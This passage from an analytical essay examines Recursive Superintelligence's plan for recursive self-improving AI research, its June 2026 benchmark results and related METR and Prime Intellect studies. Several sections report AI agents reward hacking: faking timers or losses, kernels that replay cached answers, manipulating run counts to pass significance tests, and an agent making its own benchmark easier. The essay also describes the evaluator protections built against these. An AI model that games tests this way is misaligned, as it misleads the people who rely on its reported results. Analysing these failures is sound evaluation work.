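Such a reviewer is a weak filter when good papers are rare. Suppose 10 papers in 100 are good, and the reviewer judges both good and bad papers correctly 63% of the time. It will accept about 6 good papers and 33 bad ones, so only about one accepted paper in six is good. At 71% accuracy, about one in five is good. A research loop that built on the accepted papers would build mostly on bad ones.

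### What existed by the end of 2025

By then, most of the parts of a self-improving research system existed, but none of these systems combined them.

| Part | Working by the end of 2025 | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing and implementing changes | The DGM did both for its own tools and working methods | The same for the design and training of a large model |
| Validating results | Automatic tests of code and of questions with known answers | A reliable evaluator for research without such tests |
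| Choosing what to try next | Archives, with parents picked by a fixed formula or by their descendants' results | A system that improved its own rule for choosing |
| Improving the improver | Promptbreeder's mutation prompts and the DGM's 11-point gain over a fixed improver | Evidence that each round made the next one faster |
| Changing the model | SEAL, in which a model wrote its own training data and trained on it | A loop in which the improved model designed its successor |
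| Completing a research project | The AI Scientist, from idea to finished paper | Findings that improved the system itself |

Computing cost explains much of the right-hand column. Each trial in the DGM involved changing some code and running a few dozen programming tasks, which cost a few hundred dollars in total. If the system rewrote its model's training script instead, every trial would include a training run. The system would then need either a much larger budget or experiments on small models whose results carried over to large ones.

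## The plan of May 2026: AI research first, other sciences after

Recursive launched in May 2026 to build a system that combines these parts. The company was four months old and had fewer than 30 employees, according to The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million to build AI* (2026). The Decoder noted that Recursive had not published any technical results, so at that point the case for the plan consisted of the argument in its launch announcement.

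Recursive Superintelligence argues that AI should take over AI research, which people still do mostly by hand, and move on to other sciences once it is good at improving AI. The company's reason is that learned methods have repeatedly replaced hand-designed ones in AI. It wants the AI to search in an open-ended way, as evolution does. In its account, biological evolution and human culture produced intelligence, and later science, by building up an archive of varied discoveries, each of which made others possible.

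The premise about AI's history supports automating research, and the premise about evolution supports making the automated search open-ended. A lab could accept one without the other, for instance by accepting only the first and automating research towards a fixed goal.

### What evolution shows about speed and cost

A simple process can produce general intelligence, as evolution did. Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, called evolution the only approach that is certain to work, because it has already worked once. He also explained that evolution did not run out of problems because each solution creates new ones. Gazelles, for example, create an opportunity for cheetahs, which create one for the microorganisms that live inside them.

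The word "archive" fits culture better than biology, because a library keeps ideas that nobody currently uses, while evolution cannot restart from an extinct species.

Evolution's success is also weak evidence of how likely it was to produce intelligence. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) pointed out that any species able to ask about those odds will find that evolution produced it, even if intelligence arises on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. They thought this objection could be answered wholly or partly, depending on disputed questions about how to reason from such evidence, and that human evolution should still make human-level AI seem more feasible.

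They also noted that evolution need not be the easiest method to copy. GV unintentionally gives an example when it compares the brain to birds and says that once people understood aerodynamics, they built aircraft that fly much faster than any bird. Engineers designed those aircraft using that understanding rather than by breeding them.

Copying evolution directly would be absurdly expensive. Ajeya Cotra, in an influential report on when AI might match people, estimated the computation that all animal brains have done since the first nervous systems, about 600 million years ago. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes the calculation:

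10²¹ animals × 10⁴ operations a second each × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ operations

The typical animal in this estimate is a tiny worm. A million processors, each doing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would need about three trillion years to do the same amount of computation.

Sempere objected that the estimate covers brains but leaves out their surroundings. A brain reacts to what the animal senses, so a simulation has to compute the world as well. That might take very little computing power if a world like the computer game Minecraft is enough, since Sempere estimated that such a world needs roughly 500 billion operations a second. Simulating a whole planet with a realistic atmosphere could take far more computing power than any supercomputer has.

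Shulman and Bostrom had argued that a simple artificial world might work better than a realistic one, because its designers could make it reward intelligence. Much of natural evolution went into other things, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites. They thought that avoiding this waste might save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude of computation, but found no good way to choose between those figures. If Cotra's total fell by 25 orders of magnitude, one of the processors above could finish the computation in ten seconds. If it fell by 5, a million of them would need about 30 million years.

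These estimates are for a search that starts from nothing. Recursive starts from language models that have already learned from a large part of what people have written, so human culture, which develops much faster, is a closer comparison. In a talk on Recursive's work on 1 July 2026, Socher said that someone born in 1900 could have lived through the first powered flight in 1903 and the Moon landing in 1969. But the engineers behind this progress were already intelligent, and they could test their designs in the air. The comparison supports Recursive's plan only to the extent that AI can already do good research.

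### AI-generating algorithms

The second premise goes back to *AI-GAs*, in which Clune contrasted two ways of building general AI. On the manual path, researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence one by one and then work out how to combine them. Clune listed more than 50 candidate building blocks and doubted the list was complete. The alternative was an AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA, which would learn as much of this as possible on its own.

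Clune's main evidence was the history of computer vision. Researchers first tried to program vision by hand, which worked badly. They then designed detectors for features such as edges and textures, and let machine learning decide how to use them. From around 2012, they had enough data and computing power to let machine learning produce the whole system, including the features, and this worked better. Clune expected learned components to replace hand-designed ones in machine learning itself, and he divided the work into three pillars.

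1. **Learning the architecture**, meaning the parts of a neural network and how they connect. An outer search tries out designs, trains each of them, and uses the results to pick new ones.
2. **Learning the learning algorithm.** One method, MAML, searches for starting weights from which ordinary training can master any of a family of tasks in a few steps. Another trains a network whose internal activity does the learning, so that it gets better at a new task without changing its weights.
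3. **Generating the training environments.** POET was an early attempt at this. In another, a network called a Generative Teaching Network produced training images for a second network, which learned to recognise real handwritten digits four times faster than it did from real examples. The generated images looked like nothing a person would recognise.

Clune considered the third pillar the hardest because he did not know how to score an environment. Scoring it by how intelligent its agents become would fail for the same reason that nobody could breed intelligent bacteria using IQ tests, since they would all score zero. His best suggestion was to favour environments that agents from earlier environments learn faster than beginners do, as long as those agents still have something to learn there.

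In his view, an AI-GA could also aim at a fixed target, such as passing for a person in conversation, and stop when it succeeded, instead of being open-ended. He accepted that the manual path used computing power more efficiently and would probably produce better systems in the near to medium term. He thought an AI-GA was more likely to reach general AI first, but he was very uncertain.

The record since then is mixed. When Clune wrote, an automatic search had produced the best architecture on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. The Vision Transformer followed a year later and, as The Next Web notes, reshaped the field. It has fewer built-in assumptions about images than earlier networks did, which fits Clune's trend, but people designed it, including Alexey Dosovitskiy, now a co-founder of Recursive. Language models similarly learn grammar and facts that linguists once tried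 to write down, but people have designed most of their architecture and training process.

Socher made the same point about language in his July talk, quoting an old joke from machine translation, "Whenever I fire a linguist, my accuracy goes up." He acknowledged that even today's more unified architectures involve many manual processes, which he sees as the next thing to automate.

That step may be harder than the earlier ones. Computer vision researchers had millions of labelled images and a clear score, the share of images a program labelled correctly. But each data point in research is an experiment that someone has to pay for, and it is often unclear how valuable a good result is.

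Recursive also has a shortcut that Clune lacked in 2019, when he imagined agents becoming intelligent in simulated worlds. Existing models can work directly on the programs that make them, which the company sums up in the slogan that AI is code and AI can now code. Socher said that models had become able to write code over long enough periods only in the six to eight months before his talk. That ability solves much of the implementation problem, but a system that writes excellent code can still choose poor ideas or misjudge its results.

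### Socher's criterion

Socher told TechCrunch that real recursive self-improvement requires automating ideation, implementation and validation. NDTV, summarising the interview, adds that he expects such an AI to develop a new awareness of its own shortcomings. That awareness need not be anything like consciousness. The Darwin Gödel Machine had a simple version of it, in which a model read the record of a failed task and proposed a fix.

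In July, Socher made the criterion stricter by also requiring the AI to have full access to its own machinery, from the initial training on large datasets to reinforcement learning and the code around the model, and to use that access to update the whole system in its next version. He called using such a system to improve some other small model an important milestone but "not actual RSI" (recursive self-improvement).

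The Darwin Gödel Machine nearly meets the first version of the criterion for programming, but it fails the stricter version because its language model never changed. The AI Scientist automated all three steps for short papers but did not change itself.

The criterion does not specify who chooses the problem. Zitong Yang, who told Schlak that verification was the main gap, also objected on this point. He said a truly self-learning system would need only the instruction to develop a superintelligence, and would work out the smaller tasks itself. With current models, he said, people still decide which part of the code the AI should improve. Recursive's staff likewise picked the benchmarks for its first tests. People also helped with validation. Socher said the team had worked with Nvidia to check one set of results for reward hacking.

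The company did not claim to have met the criterion that summer. In Amazon's announcement of 28 July, Socher said that the scientific method itself could be automated "if we can close that loop properly". Clune told Schlak that self-improving AI had about a 10% chance of existing within two years and a 50% chance within five. Even a founder, with reason to be optimistic, therefore thought success by mid-2028 was unlikely.

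### "50,000 PhDs" and "Level 1"

GV, which co-led the investment, says that Recursive's first goal is to train a system with the capability of "50,000 PhDs", starting with the science of AI. The Next Web's version is "50,000 doctors", presumably meaning people with doctorates, and it credits the figure to company materials.

GV does not explain how to measure this. It could refer to the amount of work, in which case computing power matters as much as the model. If 50,000 researchers each ran one five-minute training experiment an hour, they would keep about 4,200 GPUs busy. It could also refer to what 50,000 experts could achieve together, which is close to the standard for superintelligence that Genewein and colleagues proposed. A system could meet the first standard by running a vast number of mediocre experiments and still fall far short of the second.

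GV also says that the system learns to identify its own limitations, write its own benchmarks and rewrite its own code. Writing benchmarks would help it find useful problems, much as POET generated new courses for its walkers. But using the same benchmarks to judge whether the system had improved would be risky, because it could raise its score by making them easier, as one of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents in effect did. A separate test that the system can neither see nor edit would prevent the most obvious forms of this.

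The only dated milestone was a "Level 1" autonomous training system, which The Next Web said the company planned to launch publicly in mid-2026. The outlet placed this launch after the system with 50,000 doctorates. That order is hard to believe, because the company had published no results and would have had only weeks to complete both.

Recursive published results from an automated research system on time, in June, but it is unclear whether that system was Level 1. The term appears in neither Socher's July talk nor the Amazon announcement. Socher described what the company had as a first version of its "Eureka machine". The June system could run training experiments automatically, which might be all that Level 1 meant, but he said it was not yet recursive self-improvement.

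### Which earlier methods could fill the loop

The founders' earlier research includes candidates for every part of the research loop. The right-hand column lists what the company or its investor had said about each part by the end of July.

| Part of the loop | Earlier method that could supply it | Public statements about Recursive's system |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a problem | POET's generated tasks, or the regret estimates of PLR and ACCEL | GV says it writes its own benchmarks |
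| Proposing an idea | A language model that rewrites earlier solutions, as in Promptbreeder | It uses what it has learned from earlier experiments |
| Implementing the idea | A coding agent that improves its own tools, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine | It can work on code over long periods |
| Validating the result | Rainbow Teaming's search for failures, aimed at the evaluator | It checks for reward hacking and for variation between runs |
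| Choosing what to build on | A MAP-Elites archive, or the Darwin Gödel Machine's formula for picking parents | It runs many lines of research, keeps useful context and combines promising branches |

Most of the statements come from the slides for Socher's Recursive talk and describe what the system does, but not how it does it. Amazon's announcement mentions quality-diversity methods, self-improving coding agents and automated red-teaming, but as the founders' earlier work. Schlak found the founders guarded about exactly how the company was proceeding.

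The last row matters most for the claim that the search is open-ended. "Combines promising branches" could describe an archive that keeps weak but unusual programs so that later programs can build on them. It could equally describe a system that keeps the five best programs and merges them, a slightly broader version of Karpathy's keep-or-undo loop. If the record of a run showed that some of the best programs descended from ones that had scored badly, that would indicate the first kind of system.

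Clune has at least stated an intention for validation. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, he promises that the company will prioritise safety and continue to develop methods for finding a model's failures, including Rainbow Teaming.

### Why AI comes first

AI research is the obvious place to start because its experiments are programs. One GPU could run a five-minute training experiment 288 times a day if the program took no time to start up and compile. If that takes another minute, the number falls to 240. If every idea then gets ten runs to rule out luck, one GPU can test about 24 ideas a day.

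Laboratory tests in biology often take days or weeks because cells have to grow or reactions have to finish. The table compares the training run with a hypothetical laboratory that tests 96 samples at once and waits a week for the results.

| | Five-minute training run, one GPU | One-week laboratory test, 96 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Tests a day | 288 | about 14 |
| Time for 100 tests that each depend on the last | 8 hours 20 minutes | almost two years |

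The obstacle in the second row is the bigger one. A laboratory can run more tests a day by buying more equipment, but that doesn't speed up a chain of discoveries in which each experiment depends on the one before. The same is true of computing. An Amazon executive said in the July announcement that the company's cloud would turn "months of sequential research into days of parallel discovery". That works for experiments that don't need each other's results. In a research loop, extra GPUs let the system try more variations at each step, but the number of steps stays the same unless one of the extra variations leads to a shortcut.

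AI research also has the advantage that its discoveries, such as a better way of training models, can improve the system that makes them. This is the recursive part of the plan. Discoveries in other sciences don't improve the system as directly. A better battery, for example, does not help it find the next one.

But the speed advantage depends on the size of the experiment. The Amazon deal is worth $410 million over several years. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, that would buy about 1.6 billion five-minute single-GPU runs, or about 800 week-long runs on 1,000 GPUs each. If the research loop needs week-long runs, it is as slow as the invented laboratory. Starting with AI therefore helps mainly if discoveries made on small models also work on large ones.

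Quick experiments may also train the wrong skill for the sciences that come later. A system with 288 attempts a day can try mediocre ideas and keep the ones that score well. If it got only one round of results a week, it would have to judge most ideas before testing them. Success on five-minute runs is weak evidence that it could do this.

### From training runs to laboratories

Socher described the second stage in his July talk. He wants the Eureka machine to cover physics, chemistry, biology, medicine, economics and other fields, and he used Lem's argument that science will run short of people. He thinks the same loop of ideation, implementation and validation applies to almost every science. In support, he cited the philosopher Karl Popper, who described science as proposing theories and then trying to refute them, with the fittest surviving. Popper's account fits the loop well, but it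 fits an archive less obviously, because Popper wanted scientists to choose the theory that holds up best, and an archive also keeps the ones that do not.

The machine would have four parts, with a swarm of AI agents working across them.

1. A model of existing knowledge, including search. Socher also runs You.com, which sells web search for AI agents, so he has a commercial interest in this part.
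2. Measurements from all the sciences.
3. Simulations of what nobody can yet measure.
4. Automated laboratories that run physical experiments when the other parts are not enough, or as a final check.

Much depends on the third part. "Anything you can simulate, you can verify", Socher said, and AI can then solve it. If this worked for most sciences, the second stage could be nearly as fast as the first. It works for a planet's orbit, because the laws are known and the simulation is accurate. But for a disease that nobody understands, scientists would have to discover the mechanism before they could simulate it. Socher made the same point on one of his slides: "You cannot simulate what you do not know."

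An inaccurate simulator is also a flawed evaluator, and a powerful search will exploit its flaws. If a simulator overrates sticky molecules, for example, the search will return the stickiest molecules it can find. Only a physical test would reveal the mistake, so the fourth part has to happen throughout the search, with laboratory results used to correct the simulator.

Faster thinking does little to shorten a project that is mostly laboratory work. If a project takes two weeks of thinking and eight weeks of laboratory work, an AI that does all the thinking instantly shortens it from ten weeks to eight. NDTV reports that Socher expects computing power to become humanity's main tool against its greatest problems, so that people will have to decide which disease to cure first. For projects like this one, laboratory capacity would still limit how many diseases researchers could work on, even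 with more computing power.

Better ideas can shorten that queue because fewer of them need testing. Suppose an AI designs proteins to bind to a target, and each design has an independent 10% chance of working (an invented rate). A laboratory would need to test 29 designs to be 95% sure of finding one that binds, and those would fit in one batch of 96. If the chance were 1%, it would need to test 299, or four batches. Socher's second stage looks realistic for a problem like this, with a quick test and a good source of ideas. To become a medicine, a protein that binds must also be safe and work in patients, and those trials take years however good the design is.

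The second stage does not strictly depend on the first, since an AI that never improves itself could still suggest proteins to test. A company could move into biology with the best general model available and spend its money on laboratories rather than on self-improvement. Recursive's order makes more sense if self-improvement produces a much better AI researcher within a few years, because every science would then benefit from having waited for it.

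## The first tests of the research system, June 2026

Recursive published its first technical results on 11 June 2026, about a month after its launch. Its research system had beaten the best public results on three benchmarks for training and running AI models.

Recursive describes a system that runs the research loop on its own once people give it an objective, such as a lower loss. It pursues many lines of research at once, keeps a record of earlier experiments, merges promising branches, and checks whether better scores come from luck or reward hacking.

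Suppose, using invented numbers, that one line of research finds a learning-rate schedule that improves the five-minute training task by 0.004 bits per byte, and another finds a change to the model that improves it by 0.006. Combining them might improve it by 0.010, or by less if both fix the same weakness, so the system has to test the combination as a new idea. Memory is useful when an experiment fails. A note that smaller batches hurt a small model saves the system from repeating the test and can also prompt a second try once the model has grown.

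Recursive has not explained how the system chooses which branches to continue, how many it keeps or what it remembers. The company says only that the design "harnesses principles of open-ended algorithms".

| Benchmark | Task | Score | Best earlier result | Recursive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NanoChat Autoresearch | Train the best small language model in five minutes on one GPU | Bits per byte (lower is better) | 0.9372 | 0.9109 |
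| NanoGPT Speedrun | Train a small language model to a set quality as fast as possible on eight GPUs | Seconds | 79.7 | 77.5 |
| SOL-ExecBench | Write 235 fast GPU programs | 0.5 for a good standard program, 1 for the estimated hardware limit | 0.699 | 0.754 |

### NanoChat: the best model in five minutes

The first task comes from autoresearch, a program Karpathy (2026) released in March that tries changes to training code and keeps or undoes each one. The user writes instructions in a plain text file, and an agent makes all the edits to the 630 lines of training code. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. The same 20 changes made a somewhat larger model train 11% faster.

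Some critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, the automated tuning of models that large labs had used for years. He replied that the older methods were far weaker, because his agent could write any code and learn from earlier experiments. He also wanted to imitate a whole research community instead of a single agent following a single path. A public project called autoresearch@home did something like this, with several dozen people and hundreds of their agents improving the same program. Recursive used the project's best program as its main comparison.

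The score, bits per byte, depends on the probability p that the model gives to each piece of text that actually comes next. Each piece adds −log₂ p bits, so a probability of one half adds 1 bit and a probability of one quarter adds 2.

bits per byte = (sum of −log₂ p over all pieces) / (number of bytes in the text)

A one-million-byte text would compress to about 117,000 bytes at 0.9372 bits per byte and to about 114,000 bytes, or 2.8% less, at Recursive's 0.9109.

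Recursive also reported that its program reached the score of Karpathy's original overnight run about 1.3 times as fast as the community's program did.

A faster GPU fits more training into five minutes, so scores from different GPUs are not comparable. Recursive's system searched on Nvidia's H100, and the company then moved the best program to the newer B200 to compare it with the public results. The company averaged ten runs with different random starting numbers. The comparison is sound, though it may slightly understate the result because the system had not searched on the B200.

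Karpathy's starting program already contained many good design decisions, so Recursive also started the system from a plain Transformer, the standard design for language models, with a standard optimizer (the rule that turns errors into adjustments of the model's weights). The score fell from 1.059 to 0.9344, slightly better than the community's 0.9372 but 0.0235 worse than the result of the search that began with Karpathy's program. Starting from the human design improved the result by almost as much as the Karpathy-based search's lead over the community, at least in the time the system had.

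### A memory for word pairs

Recursive credits the NanoChat result to changes in the model's architecture, optimizer, training schedule and compiler settings, among other things. One of the biggest gains came from giving the model a better memory for the last few words.

In a Transformer, attention lets each position in a text collect information from earlier positions. The information at each position is a list of numbers called its value. The starting program already had a table with a row of learned numbers for each token (a word or part of a word), and it added the token's row to the value at that position. Recursive's system added tables for pairs and triples of neighbouring tokens. The lookup for a pair works roughly as follows, with invented numbers.

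1. The model takes the current token and the one before it. Say "New" is token 412 and "York" is token 7,305.
2. With 10,000 different tokens there are 100 million possible pairs, too many for each to have its own row. A hash, which is a fixed formula, therefore turns the pair into a row number. A simple one multiplies the first token by 7, adds the second and keeps the last three digits: 7 × 412 + 7,305 = 10,189, which gives row 189.
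3. The model reads row 189. During training, the numbers in that row have shifted towards whatever helps to predict the text after "New York", such as "City".
4. A gate, whose setting the model also learns, determines how much of the row goes into the value.

Some pairs have to share a row. For example, the pair of tokens 100 and 489 would also land in row 189, because 7 × 100 + 489 = 1,189. Sharing does limited harm as long as most of the pairs that share a row are rare, and the gate can reduce the table's influence where it does not help.

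Without the table, the model would need several calculations to work out that "York" after "New" means a city in America. Reading a row takes almost no time, and any time saved in a five-minute run can go into more training. According to a slide in the July talk for Recursive, the alternatives would have been slower.

Socher presented this in the talk as one of several "truly interesting novel ideas". It was new to the NanoChat program, but the central technique was already public. Record 62 in the NanoGPT Speedrun had introduced a hashed table of token pairs, which its human inventor had based partly on an idea from 2017. In April, METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a classification of the contest's first 77 records and rated the table among the deeper ideas in the contest's history. Recursive's system, or the language model inside it, extended the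 technique to token triples, put it in a different part of the network and added gates. This is useful, ordinary research, and much human work on the speedrun also adapts known techniques.

Nobody outside the company can tell whether the system devised the table independently or reproduced it from training data. Recursive acknowledges this problem for the plain-Transformer test, where the underlying models may have been trained on many public techniques, including the community's. No public program scored as well as 0.9109, so training data cannot explain the whole result, but most of the program's components could have come from it.

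METR (2026) found models doing this on the speedrun in a later study, which started agents from record 12, set in November 2024. Claude Opus 4.7 said it would "apply known speedrun improvements" and named a technique from record 14. GPT-5.5 used techniques very similar to those in records 18, 22 and 24 without mentioning where they came from, so a log with no sign of recall is weak evidence that a model's ideas are original.

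### The NanoGPT Speedrun

The speedrun fixes the quality of the model and measures the training time, the reverse of the five-minute task. Under the rules Jordan (2024) set in *Modded-NanoGPT*, contestants train a language model on eight H100 GPUs until its loss on a fixed set of web text is 3.28 or less. The loss is the average of −ln p over all tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. A loss of 3.28 is equivalent, on average, to choosing among about 27 (e^3.28) equally likely tokens. Contestants may change almost anything except the stream of training and test text.

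The first entry, in May 2024, took 45 minutes. By June 2026 the best time was 79.7 seconds, and Recursive's system cut it by 2.8%, to 77.5 seconds.

That is a good result by the standards of the contest. A few weeks earlier, *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) described how three Yale students took 0.6 seconds off the record after dozens of failed experiments. METR asked two leading contributors about six of their records, which each gained between 0.3% and 3.1%. From such interviews and an AI judge's estimates, METR put the human effort at very roughly 16 hours for each 1% gain. At that rate, Recursive's gain would have taken a person about 44 hours, not counting time spent thinking about the problem in the background.

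METR ran its own agents on six models, giving each up to five days and $10,000 to beat a record of 85.56 seconds. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, improved on the record by about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 improved on it by about 1%. Recursive's system gained nearly twice as much, even though it started from a faster program, where improvements should be harder to find. However, it may have used a far larger budget.

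The maintainer adjusts an announced time before it becomes an official record, because even GPUs of the same type differ slightly in speed. The contestant times the existing record program and then the new one on their own machine. The maintainer checks the difference and subtracts it from the existing official time. In METR's example, the existing program had an official time of 86.10 seconds but took 86.74 on the contestant's machine. The new program took 86.22 there, 0.52 seconds less, so the new official record was 85.58.

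This procedure might explain why Wang (2026), in a post on the day of Recursive's announcement, gave the time as 77.34 seconds, with a link to the contest's code. In his July talk, Socher still listed 77.5 seconds as the state of the art and did not mention whether the maintainer had accepted it. Even accepted records tend not to last, since the contest's first 77 came in about 22 months, or one every nine days on average.

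### SOL-ExecBench

The third benchmark tests kernels, small programs that perform one operation on a GPU, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Most of an AI model's computing time goes to running kernels, so faster kernels make models cheaper to train and use. SOL stands for "speed of light", engineers' slang for the hardware's maximum possible speed.

A kernel scores 0.5 if it matches the speed of an optimized version written with PyTorch, the standard software for machine learning. It scores 1 if it reaches a calculated estimate of the hardware's limit. The 235 tasks come from real workloads. Recursive averaged 0.754, compared with 0.699 for the best result on the leaderboard.

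Recursive describes this as an 18% reduction in the remaining gap:

(0.754 − 0.699) / (1 − 0.699) = 0.055 / 0.301 = 18%

The same improvement is 8% of the old score, or 28% of the old lead over PyTorch (0.055 / 0.199). None of these percentages is an increase in speed, because the score is a position between two reference points, not a running time. The gap to the hardware limit is probably the most useful divisor because it shows how much room is left, but the limit is an estimate. If the true limit is lower, the system closed more than 18% of the real gap.

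In the talk for Recursive, Socher gave the scores of two other companies' systems, 0.690 for doubleAI and 0.564 for Cursor. He said that nobody on his team had specialised in writing kernels and that the search took a couple of days. This is the clearest sign in the June results that the system could produce expert work in a field where its builders were not experts.

It also makes checking harder, because people without that expertise may not recognise a fake. For example, a kernel that saves its answer from a practice call and returns it in the timed call would look extremely fast while doing none of the work. Recursive asked Nvidia to help check the kernels for reward hacks, and Socher said they all "eventually" passed.

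### Luck and reward hacking

A search that tries many programs and keeps whatever scores well finds flaws in the test as well as better programs. The autoresearch@home community had hundreds of agents at work, and its best program contained some minor reward hacks. Recursive removed them before making its comparison. The figure of 0.9372 is therefore Recursive's own measurement of a program it had altered, and the size of Recursive's lead depends a little on what it counted as a hack.

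METR changed its evaluator after several rounds in which agents cheated on early versions of its speedrun task. It moved the timer and the scoring into files that the agents could not edit.

| Way to cheat | METR's protection |
|---|---|
| Stop the clock or report a false time | Only the protected program controls the timer |
| Bring along a model that is already trained | The program checks that the model is untrained before starting the clock |
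| Report a false loss | The agent's code returns only predictions, and the protected program works out the loss |

None of these would have been necessary for an honest programmer. An evaluator that is good enough for a few submissions a month can fail when a system submits thousands, even if the system never cheats, because some will score well by chance.

The speedrun shows how this happens. Training runs vary, so Jordan requires enough of them to show that the average loss meets the target at a significance level of p < 0.01. In other words, a program that falls just short has at most a 1% chance of passing by luck. For one submission, that is a reasonable risk. But if an agent tests 700 useless changes, as many as Karpathy's agent made in total, about seven will pass by luck. The chance that at least one will pass is

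1 − 0.99⁷⁰⁰ = 99.9%

To bring the overall risk back down to 1%, the evaluator would need to require p < 0.000014 for each change or retest every apparent winner with new runs. METR retested the winners, and the apparent progress of two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, disappeared.

Other results were real but nearly worthless. One of Opus 4.8's changes extended training past the planned end until the loss happened to reach the target. One of GPT-5.5's stopped updating part of the network once the loss was within about 0.001 of the target. The speedrun's maintainer rejected both as brittle because they were fitted so closely to one number that they would not help anyone train another model. He estimated that about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's came from changes worth accepting.

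An automatic evaluator would have accepted these changes because they reduce the training time. Recursive's plan depends on discoveries that also work on larger models, so whether such changes contributed to its 2.2 seconds matters more for the plan than the record does.

### What ordinary coding agents can do

In August, the AI company Prime Intellect published *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, the largest public comparison of AI models on research of this kind. The company ran 18 models on a variant of the speedrun, with 153 runs in total, some lasting more than a week. The variant counts training steps instead of seconds, so faster kernels do not help and most of the gains have to come from better optimizers and schedules.

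Each agent had eight GPUs, no internet access and a short instruction to keep reducing the number of steps. The starting program needed 3,290 steps, and the best human entry, still awaiting acceptance, needed 2,600. To claim an improvement, an agent had to run its program eight times, with random starting numbers it could not choose, and reach an average loss of 3.27859, slightly stricter than 3.28. In earlier experiments, some models had passed the statistical test by manipulating the number of runs.

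| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Share of the gap to the human entry closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 81.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 53.6% |
| Kimi K3 with Prime Intellect's agent software | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52.2% |
| Kimi K3 with the Kimi Code software | 3,135 | 2,974 | 45.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 35.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8.1% |

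Two runs of the same model differed by about 54 steps after 24 hours, so the small differences in the table mean little. The large ones are real, and Prime Intellect found that they came mainly from how carefully a model experimented, because nearly all the models came up with similar ideas. Weaker models gave up on an idea after one bad run or a crash caused by their own code. Stronger ones repeated borderline tests and checked after each improvement whether older parts of the program were still useful. Kimi K3 deleted two mechanisms behind its previous record after a new one made them unnecessary.

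Agents also measured the noise themselves in 62 of about 100 runs, checking an estimate from Prime Intellect that was slightly too high. In 42 runs, the agent discovered that running the same program twice from the same random starting numbers gives slightly different results, because GPUs do not always add numbers in the same order. This variation is much smaller than the usual noise, so an agent that knows about it can compare two programs from the same starting numbers and detect smaller improvements with the same amount of compute.

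None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. Prime Intellect could not tell whether this was a limit of the models or of the speedrun, where small adjustments earn most of the reward. Results on other versions of the task are less impressive. According to a summary on Backlist's *NanoGPT-Bench* page, coding agents recovered 9.3% of human progress, mostly by tuning numerical settings. Those agents had less than three days to match five months of human work on the speedrun, so the figure is not directly comparable with Fable 5's 81.7%.

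### How much is due to Recursive's method

The Prime Intellect study suggests another possible explanation for Recursive's results. With the same instruction and hardware, replacing GPT-5.5 with Fable 5 saved about 500 steps. Replacing the software around Kimi K3 saved 44, a difference that could be due to chance. If the same holds for Recursive's benchmarks, much of its lead may come from the language model it used, which the company has not disclosed.

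The company has not disclosed its computing budget either. Socher said that the NanoChat search took a little more than a day or two, but the amount of work done in that time depends on how many GPUs it used. One GPU could run at most 576 five-minute experiments in two days, while a hundred could run 57,600, about 80 times as many as Karpathy's agent ran. With that many attempts, a simple search might also have overtaken the community.

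An ablation, in which researchers remove one part of a system and measure how much performance drops, would separate these explanations. The Darwin Gödel Machine's developers did this by running it without its archive. For Recursive, the natural version would compare the full system with Karpathy's keep-or-undo rule, using the same model and the same number of GPU-hours for each. Recursive has published no such comparison, so the June results show that the whole system works well, but not that its open-ended parts contributed anything.

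A similar test on the finished programs would also be useful, because programs accumulate parts that do nothing during long searches. In an earlier study, Prime Intellect removed the components of its agents' programs one at a time. An especially thorough round of removals on one program, with some settings readjusted, saved about 20 more steps, because some of the components had been making the program worse.

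### Is a search for a better score open-ended?

All three benchmarks have a fixed goal, and Lehman and Stanley's robots did better without one. A fixed goal does not rule out open-endedness under the 2024 definition, which considers only what a system produces and counts AlphaGo as open-ended even though it played to win. But improvements on each benchmark must eventually run out, because no kernel can run faster than the hardware allows and no model can predict text better than the text's inherent unpredictability permits.

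The speedrun's history shows that a contest with a fixed goal can still have unexpected results. Its third record introduced Muon, an optimizer that cut the time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. People outside the contest recognised that Muon had other uses, and, as METR notes, developers later used it to train much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

Recursive's graph for NanoChat leaves out every program that failed to beat the best score so far. In an open-ended search, one would expect some of the best programs to have weak ancestors, but the graph cannot show whether any did. The company has released files from the runs so that others can inspect and build on the system's outputs. They can check a program's score with the finished program alone, but to trace its ancestry they would also need a record of the weaker programs.

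In the full agent logs that Prime Intellect published, when Fable 5 could no longer improve its program with single changes, it began to test pairs of changes that each made the result worse alone but improved it together. This is the same pattern as the large model and small batches, which MAP-Elites could combine but Karpathy's loop could not. Fable 5 did this with ordinary agent software and an instruction to beat the current best. A capable model can apparently pursue a change despite a bad score when it has a reason to, so an archive is less necessary than it was for algorithms that made random changes.

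People also chose all three of Recursive's problems. POET created a harder course once its walker had learned the last one, but Recursive's system did not create new problems in these tests. For instance, it could have followed up its table of word pairs by setting itself a new test of how a model might store whole phrases as efficiently, which would have been closer to the search Recursive describes in its plan.

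## Flint, a model built with the research system, October 2026

In June, the research system had improved small programs for other people's benchmarks. On 21 October 2026, Recursive released Flint, a finished model that the system had helped to make. Flint is a language model for coding agents and is small enough to run offline on a laptop. According to Recursive's *Introducing Flint*, a small team of people and agents built it from scratch in under four months, as a practical test of the company's Eureka Machine. Flint is open-weight, so anyone can download it, and its licence lets people change it and use it commercially.

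### Why a 40-billion-parameter model fits on a laptop

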